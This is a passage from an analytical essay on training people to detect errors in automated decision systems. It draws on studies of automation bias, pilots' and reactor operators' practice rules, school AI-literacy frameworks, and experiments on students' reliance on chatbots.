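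Evidence from the armed forces is more encouraging but has a similar gap. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that people at the United States Military Academy at West Point were less prone to automation bias than the general public and had better calibrated views of AI. The study presents this as initial evidence that people with training and experience can use AI safely in military decisions. But West Point selects its students, who differ from the public in many ways besides their training. Comparing cadets before and after a particular course would give better evidence of its effect.

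Some evaluations measure confidence rather than error detection. *Beyond the Black Box* describes a 30-minute workshop in which hospital residents prompted a language model, compared its answers and learned a method for appraising them. The share who felt confident appraising AI output rose from 60.4 percent of 53 respondents in the first survey to 79.5 percent of 44 in the second.

The number of confident residents rose from 32 to 35. The surveys were anonymous, so nobody can tell whose confidence changed. If the nine people missing from the second survey had all lacked confidence, the confident share would have risen to 73 percent without anyone changing their mind. Even a real increase in confidence would not show that the residents had become better at finding mistakes.

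Direct tests of training can give disappointing results. *Effectiveness of an AI-augmented teacher feedback model* cites a study by Waldock and colleagues in which medical students identified a language model's errors with only 56 percent accuracy, even after specific training. Guessing would yield 50 percent accuracy if half the answers contained an error.

### Rules that require recent practice

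Some regulators require people to keep doing the work for which they hold a licence. Gan and Gan describe the American rules for nuclear reactor operators, who must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five twelve-hour shifts in the job each quarter to remain active. An operator who falls short must complete 40 supervised hours before returning. Operators must also pass an operating test every year and practise handling specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

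To serve on a type of aircraft, an American airline pilot must have made at least three take-offs and landings in that type within the past 90 days. This ensures some recent experience, but only of part of the job. A pilot could meet the requirement without ever having flown by hand at cruising altitude, which the pilots of Air France 447 suddenly had to do.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) encouraged airlines to include manual flying in ordinary flights and in training. Three years later, the Department of Transportation's Inspector General found that the FAA had no process to ensure that pilots who learned to use and monitor automation also stayed proficient at flying by hand. The FAA was also poorly placed to find out how often pilots flew by hand.

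The rule for reactor operators combines practice with a regular test, which makes it stronger than a practice quota alone. A benefits agency could require each officer to decide 20 claims a month without the machine, and those claims would be easy to count. But an officer who never learned which decisions were wrong might repeat the same mistakes in up to 240 claims a year.

### How to test whether someone can detect errors

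Course hours, certificates and the rate at which a person agrees with the machine do not show whether that person can now find errors in its output. Course hours measure attendance, and a certificate records that the person met a standard on a particular day. The course may have covered a different kind of error, the test may have used familiar examples, or the skill may have faded since.

A better test would use cases with known correct answers and include wrong advice from the machine on some of them. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes an experiment that could serve as a model. Six radiologists read 200 mammography examinations first without AI, then with AI, and then with AI and a map of the image areas that had influenced it. At least a month passed between sessions so that they would be less likely to remember the images. The researchers had secretly changed 30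 percent of the AI's ratings by one category, which made them wrong but plausible.

The benefits agency could do something similar with old claims it has since investigated thoroughly. An officer would first judge a set of claims unaided. At least a month later, he would judge a comparable set with recommendations, some of them wrong. Comparing his results on the two sets would help identify what he needs to practise.

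| Unaided | With wrong recommendations | Likely problem | What to practise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does well | Does well | None found | Enough to keep the skill |
| Does well | Does badly | He defers to the machine | Disagreeing with it |
| Does badly | Does badly | He lacks the skill | Judging claims unaided |

The test also has to include correct recommendations, because a course can make people suspicious of everything. On a test with only wrong recommendations, that suspicion would look like improvement. Suppose the machine gets 20 of 1,000 claims wrong. Before a course, an officer corrects 40 percent of its mistakes and wrongly overturns 2 percent of its correct decisions. This leaves 12 of the machine's errors and adds about 20 of his own, for a total of 32. After the course, he corrects 60 percent of its mistakes but overturns 8 percent of its correct decisions. This leaves 8 of the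 machine's errors and adds about 78 of his own, for a total of 86.

The number of planted errors in a test determines how far an agency can trust one person's result. *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* (Hall, 2026) describes a test set of 60 mammograms in which the AI missed a cancer in 14 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14. Such a set can reveal a large effect across a group of readers, but 14 errors of either kind are too few to assess an individual. Someone who detects half of all errors on average would catch between 4 and 10 of the 14 in most tests, and so could score 29 percent one month and 71 percent the next. With 100 planted errors, the same person would usually score between 40 and 60 percent.

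People may also be more alert in a test than at work, particularly if 30 percent of the recommendations in the test are wrong. The agency could therefore plant a few errors among an officer's ordinary files, as long as a colleague makes sure no real claimant receives a wrong decision. Someone other than the officer's manager should choose the errors, since a manager who wants good results might choose obvious ones.

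Finally, the agency should repeat the test with new files after perhaps six months, because a good result on the last day of a course may only show that people remember the examples. Israeli Patriot operators had to take regular practical examinations after they qualified, and anyone who failed was automatically removed from alert duty. Such a rule gives operators and their units a reason to keep practising, and it keeps anyone who has lost the skill from making real decisions until they regain it.

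### Where training can't help

Training can't give operators information they have no way to get. The crew that shot down the Tornado had nothing to check the machine's label against. A more expert crew might have known that the aircraft's lack of reply was weak evidence, and might have waited longer. But they still could not have identified the object, and waiting could have killed them if it had been a missile.

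Training also cannot give an operator more time. An operator with six seconds to act can practise pressing the stop button faster, but this helps only if he already knows that the machine is wrong. Practising quick responses to the machine's alarms may only make him follow them faster.

Long periods without incident are also hard to train for. The general who commissioned Hawley's investigation described the crews' work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley thinks it is unrealistic to expect constant vigilance, and wrote in 2017 that he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous system. Simulators don't fully solve this, because instructors can't simulate undiscovered faults.

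People with the knowledge and time may still accept a mistake because correcting it is more work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when that took extra effort. If an officer can accept an automated refusal with one click but has to write a page to reverse it, changing the form may prevent more errors than another training course.

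The Army eventually changed the Patriot system as well as the training. It added a setting called Weapon Safe, which prevents the system from engaging a target until an operator explicitly agrees. Hawley writes in Armed Forces Journal that his team was mildly surprised that such design changes increased the need for training, since crews also had to learn new procedures.

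## What can schools, universities and informal learning add?

Professional training can prepare a benefits officer to use a particular automated system, but the people whose claims it rejects don't get that training. At school, neither the officer nor the claimants could have known which systems they would encounter. General education can therefore only teach abilities that are useful with many systems, and educators have to hope that people will use them years later in a different setting.

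### What general education could contribute

Suppose a machine flags 90 percent of fraudulent claims and 5 percent of honest ones, and 20 of every 1,000 claims are fraudulent. Most flagged claimants will be honest, because the machine will flag 49 of the 980 honest claims and 18 of the 20 fraudulent ones. That makes 49 honest claimants out of 67, or 73 percent. Being able to do this calculation gives an officer a reason to open the file and a claimant a reason to appeal.

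People can learn to reason this way. In 2001 the psychologists Peter Sedlmeier and Gerd Gigerenzer compared two computer tutorials. One taught people to turn probabilities into counts of cases, as in the example above, and the other taught them to use Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence. Both groups could solve new kinds of problems afterwards, but those who learned to count cases improved more and retained more. But the problems supplied all the numbers, whereas an officer first has to find out how common fraud is.

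Subject knowledge gives people something to check an answer against. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) compared tutors with members of the public on decisions about tutoring. When an AI system suggested a wrong answer without explaining it, the tutors were wrong 66 percent of the time and the others 75.5 percent, so knowledge helped, but not much. People also need subject knowledge to use good advice. *Do Students Rely on AI?* (2025) examined 315 conversations in which students used ChatGPT during a quiz. In 66, the student followed correct guidance and still got the answer wrong.

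Schools can also teach pupils to look for evidence outside the page in front of them. In 2022 Sam Wineburg and colleagues reported on six lessons in *lateral reading*, which means leaving an unfamiliar website to look it up in other sources. The 271 American high school students who took the lessons became better at judging online sources than 228 similar students who did not. The officer needs the same habit to catch a plausible income figure that belongs to somebody else.

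Knowing when to contest a decision about oneself draws on all of these abilities. A woman with a Robodebt letter would have had to notice that her income had been averaged, know that she could object and still have her old payslips. There is little evidence on whether school lessons make people better at judging when to object.

### The AI literacy framework

On 18 June 2026 the European Commission and the OECD, which runs the PISA tests, launched an AI literacy framework for primary and secondary schools. More than 2,000 people from over 100 countries commented on the 2025 draft, according to Rowe (2026) in the launch announcement, *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. The final version describes three levels of progress and includes classroom activities, some of which need no AI tools.

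The framework *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI* (OECD / European Union, 2026) lists 19 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it. The competence closest to human oversight is deciding whether to accept, revise or reject an AI system's output. Three exercises for this competence give pupils something to compare the output with. At the basic level, they compare an AI solution to a maths problem with their teacher's method. Later they check AI recommendations for restaurants in their own town, and at the advanced level they test AI accounts of a historical event against trusted sources.

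In another exercise, one pupil plays a robot that sorts pictures of rubbish by fixed rules, and the class watches what happens when a picture doesn't fit the rules. This introduces distribution shift without using the term. In a third exercise, pupils watch videos of self-driving cars and discuss when human judgement should override the algorithm. Pupils also practise deciding whether a task needs AI, and Rowe says refusing to use it can be a responsible and informed choice.

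None of the 19 competences covers contesting a machine's decision about the pupil, although pupils do learn how such systems can treat people unfairly. In the exercises, pupils are also warned that there may be a mistake to find, while an officer on his three-hundredth file gets no such warning. The framework sets teaching goals but doesn't test anyone, so it can't show whether pupils who reach the advanced level rely on AI more sensibly.

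### What PISA 2029 will measure

PISA tests how well 15-year-olds can apply reading, mathematics and science. The 2029 round will add media and AI literacy as its "innovative domain", according to Teacher magazine's *PISA 2029*. The Australian Council for Educational Research will run the assessment in more than 90 countries and economies.

The OECD has published a first draft of what the new part will cover, which it may still revise. *Navigating an Evolving Digital World* (Vargas-Madriz, Piacentini and colleagues, 2026) divides media and AI literacy into five competences and recommends spending half of the testing time on two of them, analysing content and creating it. The assessment will have three kinds of material.

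| Material | Example from the draft | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Short tasks | Say in which situations you would use a chatbot | Knowledge, and what pupils say they would do |
| Long tasks | Investigate a news story with a simulated browser | What pupils do in a realistic setting |
| Questionnaire | Attitudes towards AI and dependence on digital devices | Attitudes and reported habits |

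Vargas-Madriz and colleagues want the long tasks because a multiple-choice question about an abstract situation may not reveal what a pupil would really do. These tasks come closest to measuring reliance, but none of the draft's examples compares how often pupils accept a chatbot's right answers with how often they accept its wrong ones. Without that comparison, a pupil who distrusts everything could look careful. A long task could measure reliance if pupils worked with a simulated chatbot that was sometimes wrong and were not told when it was wrong.

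Some education researchers object to the whole plan. They argue that such an influential test could make AI literacy a priority before anyone has agreed on what it is or shown that schools need to teach it.

### Do short lessons change reliance on wrong advice?

In a small experiment in 2025, Brett Puppart and Jaan Aru tested whether teaching students about ChatGPT helps them judge its recommendations. They randomly assigned final-year high school students to two groups, one of which read a text on how ChatGPT works, its limits and how to use it properly. All the students then solved maths puzzles with ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which were wrong. On average, the students followed 52.1 percent of the wrong recommendations. The text did not significantly reduce this figure, but students who had read it ignored more of the correct recommendations. It seems to have made them more suspicious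 of ChatGPT without making them better at telling correct recommendations from wrong ones.

A longer lesson with practice had better results. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) studied 116 French pupils aged 13 to 15, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop. The workshop pupils learned why language models make mistakes, then worked through examples in small groups. For each example, they predicted whether a prompt would produce a good answer, tried it and improved it if necessary. Two days later, all 116 pupils worked on six science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and three of the prompts left out important information.

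| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a poor prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a poor prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |

If we combine the first and last rows, pupils who had not attended the workshop accepted a poor prompt and asked nothing further about 48 percent of the time, compared with about 21 percent for those who had. The small difference for good prompts was not statistically significant, so there is no clear sign of the general suspicion that Puppart and Aru found. The workshop pupils also got modestly better final scores. The problems differed from the workshop examples, which suggests that the pupils had learned something they could transfer.

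The result is still weaker evidence than a randomised trial would give. The school's timetable determined which classes attended, and 27 pupils who had attended missed the test, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The researchers tested whether pupils noticed poor prompts and incomplete answers, but did not ask them to check facts against other sources. A pupil who asks good follow-up questions may still believe a false reply if it is complete and confidently worded. Two days is also too short to show whether the habit lasts until the end of the school year.

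How much adults gain from training may depend on how well they can do the task themselves. In 2022 Chun-Wei Chiang and Ming Yin gave people different tutorials before they made decisions with a machine learning model. An interactive tutorial about that model helped people who were good at the task to rely on it less when they could do better alone. None of the tutorials changed how much people who were bad at the task relied on the model. People need some knowledge of the subject to find out what is wrong with an answer, even if a lesson has told them to question it.

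Many studies of adults don't measure reliance. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), American adults played the part of a language model going through its training. Afterwards, the 141 people in this group rated their own AI literacy at 55.2 on average, compared with 51.4 for the 133 people in the control group, a difference of more than half a standard deviation. But the study was about persuasion and did not test whether people rejected wrong advice. Self-ratings are a poor substitute for such a test, since what Clerc and colleagues' pupils said about AI and their own thinking did not reliably predict how they behaved.

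### AI tutoring in mathematics

Access to AI can improve pupils' work without improving what they can do alone. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues showed this in a field experiment, published in 2025, with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised, and then they took an exam without books or computers.

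The researchers randomly assigned classes to one of three kinds of practice. Some pupils had only their notes and textbook. Others could also use a chatbot based on GPT-4 that worked much like ordinary ChatGPT. The third group used a tutor version of the same model. Its prompt included the correct solutions, teachers' advice on common mistakes, and an instruction to give hints instead of answers.

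| Compared with notes and textbook | Grades in practice, with AI | Grades in the exam, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| Tutor version | 127% higher | No significant difference |

Pupils with the ordinary chatbot often asked for the answer, so they did less of the work that would have taught them the method. The chatbot was also wrong about half the time, but that can't fully explain the harm, because these pupils' practice grades still rose. The tutor version prevented most of the harm. Its pupils more than doubled their practice grades, but they did no better in the exam than pupils with a textbook.

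A teacher who saw only the practice grades would have thought both chatbots were a great success. The pupils misjudged their learning too. Those with the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, and those with the tutor version thought they had done better in the exam than they had. The software engineers in Shen and Tamkin's study also tended to learn little when they delegated their work to AI.

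The experiment covered one school and one subject, and each exam came straight after the practice. It can't show how a full year of using either chatbot would affect pupils, or whether they would learn to use a later model better. But it is good evidence that a school should test pupils without AI before concluding that an AI tool has taught them anything.

### Knowing about AI and judging oneself

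People who know more about AI can be worse at judging how well they work with it. Daniela Fernandes, Robin Welsch and colleagues had 246 people use ChatGPT to solve 20 logic problems from the American law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population had without AI, but on average they overestimated their own scores by about four points. Those with higher AI literacy were more confident and less accurate in judging how they had done.

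This does not show that learning about AI makes people worse at judging themselves, because the researchers measured AI literacy with a questionnaire in which people rated their own abilities. Someone who overrates his knowledge of AI may also overrate his test score. Still, an agency shouldn't pick its reviewers by asking who feels confident with AI.

People have some insight into their own reliance on AI. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (2025), undergraduates who thought they had relied on AI too much often had, but the correlation was only 0.355, so their impressions accounted for about an eighth of the variation in over-reliance. Students who knew more about programming were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting misleading ones. Knowledge of the subject appears to help more dependably than general familiarity with AI.

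### Educating the engineers

Universities also educate the people who build automated systems and decide what the people overseeing them see. Cummings wrote in 2014 that most engineers and computer scientists had little or no training in how people interact with complex systems. They learn to make systems predictable, and many control engineers regard the human operator as a disturbance that a good design would remove.

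Predictability can cause problems. Cummings describes driverless mining trucks that follow exactly the same path on every trip and wear ruts in the road. The ruts make driving difficult for humans, so engineers have to program some variation into the trucks' routes.

She called for a "new breed" of engineer who understands human psychology and performance as well as control theory, Bayesian reasoning and stochastic processes, which involve chance.

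- *Human performance* includes how people interpret orders under pressure. An engineer who had studied it might have objected to a Patriot safeguard in which the order to get ready could launch a missile.
- *Control theory* is about feedback. It would help an engineer notice that the stall warning on Air France 447 could encourage the wrong action.
- *Bayesian reasoning* shows how little a missing reply from an aircraft proves when friendly aircraft are common and their equipment sometimes fails.
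- *Stochastic processes* include queues. They would help an engineer work out what happens when a blackout causes hundreds of robotaxis to request help at once.

Cummings bases her case on more than a decade of teaching engineers. She reports that her diagram of skills, rules, knowledge and expertise helped students more than the older lists of what people and machines do best. But she doesn't compare the systems that differently educated engineers went on to build, which would be hard because many people work on each system. Education also can't guarantee that an organisation will listen. The Patriot test results, for example, never reached the crews.

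### What people learn at work

A course can explain why a machine makes mistakes, but people usually learn from colleagues and from real cases which mistakes it makes in their own office. The great advantage of this informal learning over a course is that people learn from the kinds of cases they will go on to handle. Its weakness is that nobody has planned the feedback, so they may not get any.

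In an *apprenticeship*, a beginner does simple parts of a job while an expert watches and corrects. Automation can remove those parts. Matt Beane, who studied trainee surgeons in American hospitals, described in 2019 how this can happen even when the machine makes no decisions. In conventional surgery the surgeon needs help, so the trainee takes part. With a surgical robot, the surgeon can control all the instruments from a console, so the trainees Beane studied mostly watched. The few who became skilled often did so by unofficial means, such as specialising very early or operating with little supervision.

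The same could happen to new benefits officers if the machine settles every simple claim. The agency could still give newcomers some of those claims and hide the machine's answer until they have decided. They would get immediate feedback, which would usually be right because the machine is most reliable on simple claims. An experienced officer would still have to explain the disputed ones. All this would take up time that the agency bought the machine to save. Nobody has tested whether it would work as well as the old apprenticeship.

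*Talk among colleagues* can supply facts that aren't in any file, such as that a certain employer always pays overtime two months late. It also lets newcomers learn from far more cases than they have handled. But colleagues can pass on mistakes just as easily. If a whole office believes that self-employed claimants hide their income, and nobody hears how the refused claims turned out, talking will only make everyone more certain of that belief.

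*Incident reports* spread the lessons of a failure beyond the people who were there. On 1 December 1974, TWA flight 514 hit a mountain in Virginia while approaching to land near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low they could safely fly. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976 NASA began running a confidential system through which American pilots and controllers could report such events so that others could learn from them.

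In *Staying on Top of Automation*, Daeunert (2024) recommends that managers answer every fault report, even if the answer is no. Drawing on his experience as safety manager of the control tower at Frankfurt airport, he describes operators who report a fault many times, get no answer and give up, after which the people responsible for repairs assume the fault has gone. He also describes operators who work around a fault so successfully that they never report it. These are a practitioner's opinions, not research findings. Reports also cover only what somebody noticed, so a wrongful refusal that looked correct to the officer will not appear in them unless the claimant complains.

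*Public courses* reach people after they have left school. More than a million people have signed up for *Elements of AI*, a free online course that the University of Helsinki helped to create in 2018. Such a course can explain ideas that few people would work out from using a chatbot, but it can't give an officer feedback on which of last week's decisions were wrong. Enrolment figures also don't show whether people rely on AI better afterwards.

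*Self-taught use* gives people plenty of practice and sometimes good feedback. A programmer can run AI-written code to see whether it works, but a tenant who gets a wrong answer about housing law from a chatbot may never find out. *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* suggests that students who have good early experiences with AI later accept its recommendations with less scrutiny.

People can also draw the wrong lesson from feedback. Daeunert recalls that people used to rub a rejected coin against a vending machine before trying it again. When the machine accepted the coin, they believed that rubbing had removed static electricity. But the machine worked mechanically, and the coin had gone in at a slightly different angle. Someone who rewords a question to a chatbot and gets a better answer can make the same mistake, since the answer might have changed even with the original wording.

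Automation can also leave people without an older way of working to compare it with. Daeunert points out that someone who has only used the new system may feel that its advice is wrong but not know what else to do. He recommends regular practice without the automated aids, though he admits that pressure to cut costs tends to reduce this practice.

### Can judgement be taught?

Aristotle used the word *phronesis*, or practical wisdom, for the ability to recognise the right thing to do in a particular situation. *Seven Elements of Phronesis* (Koutsikouri, Hylving and colleagues, 2023) uses the idea to describe what people bring to decisions that automated systems also make. Teachers can pass on some of these elements more fully than others.

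| Element | In the benefits office | How a person might acquire it |
|---|---|---|
| General theory (*episteme*) | Knowing what the law says about irregular income | Courses and reading |
| Method (*techne*) | Knowing how to compare two income records | Instruction, then repeated practice |
| Lived experience | Remembering many claimants and what became of them | Many cases of one's own, and colleagues' accounts of theirs |
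| Intuition | Sensing that a file is wrong before knowing why | Long experience |
| Sensory perception | Hearing that a claimant has not understood the question | Meeting people in person |
| Emotions | Feeling that an eviction matters | Reflection on real cases |
| Not-knowing | Realising that the file may leave out the decisive fact | Habit, and the example of others |

The last column is partly an interpretation of the account by Koutsikouri and colleagues, which does not set out a curriculum. They do say that theory and method are the easiest to transfer, and that experience depends on how many situations a person has lived through. Their example of not-knowing is a nurse in an emergency department who keeps in mind that a routine case may hide something serious. That rule is quick to teach but harder to remember late in a shift, with a patient who seems well.

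The paper is conceptual and contains no data, and some of its claims go too far. Koutsikouri and colleagues write that automated systems cannot relate to what they don't know. But a system that defers passes cases to a person when its confidence is low, although it may be wrong with high confidence about a case unlike any in its data. Koutsikouri and colleagues also expect experience and discussion among colleagues to improve judgement. By Kahneman and Klein's conditions, neither will help much if staff never find out which claimants were honest.

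Courses can also come to teach some things that people could once learn only from experience. For example, once interviews had identified the signs that Klein's neonatal nurses relied on, other nurses could learn them from a list. A benefits agency could make a similar list by asking its best officers about claims on which they had rightly overruled the machine. New officers would still have to practise on real files, because learning from a list what a late overtime payment looks like doesn't ensure that they will stop and phone the employer when they see one.
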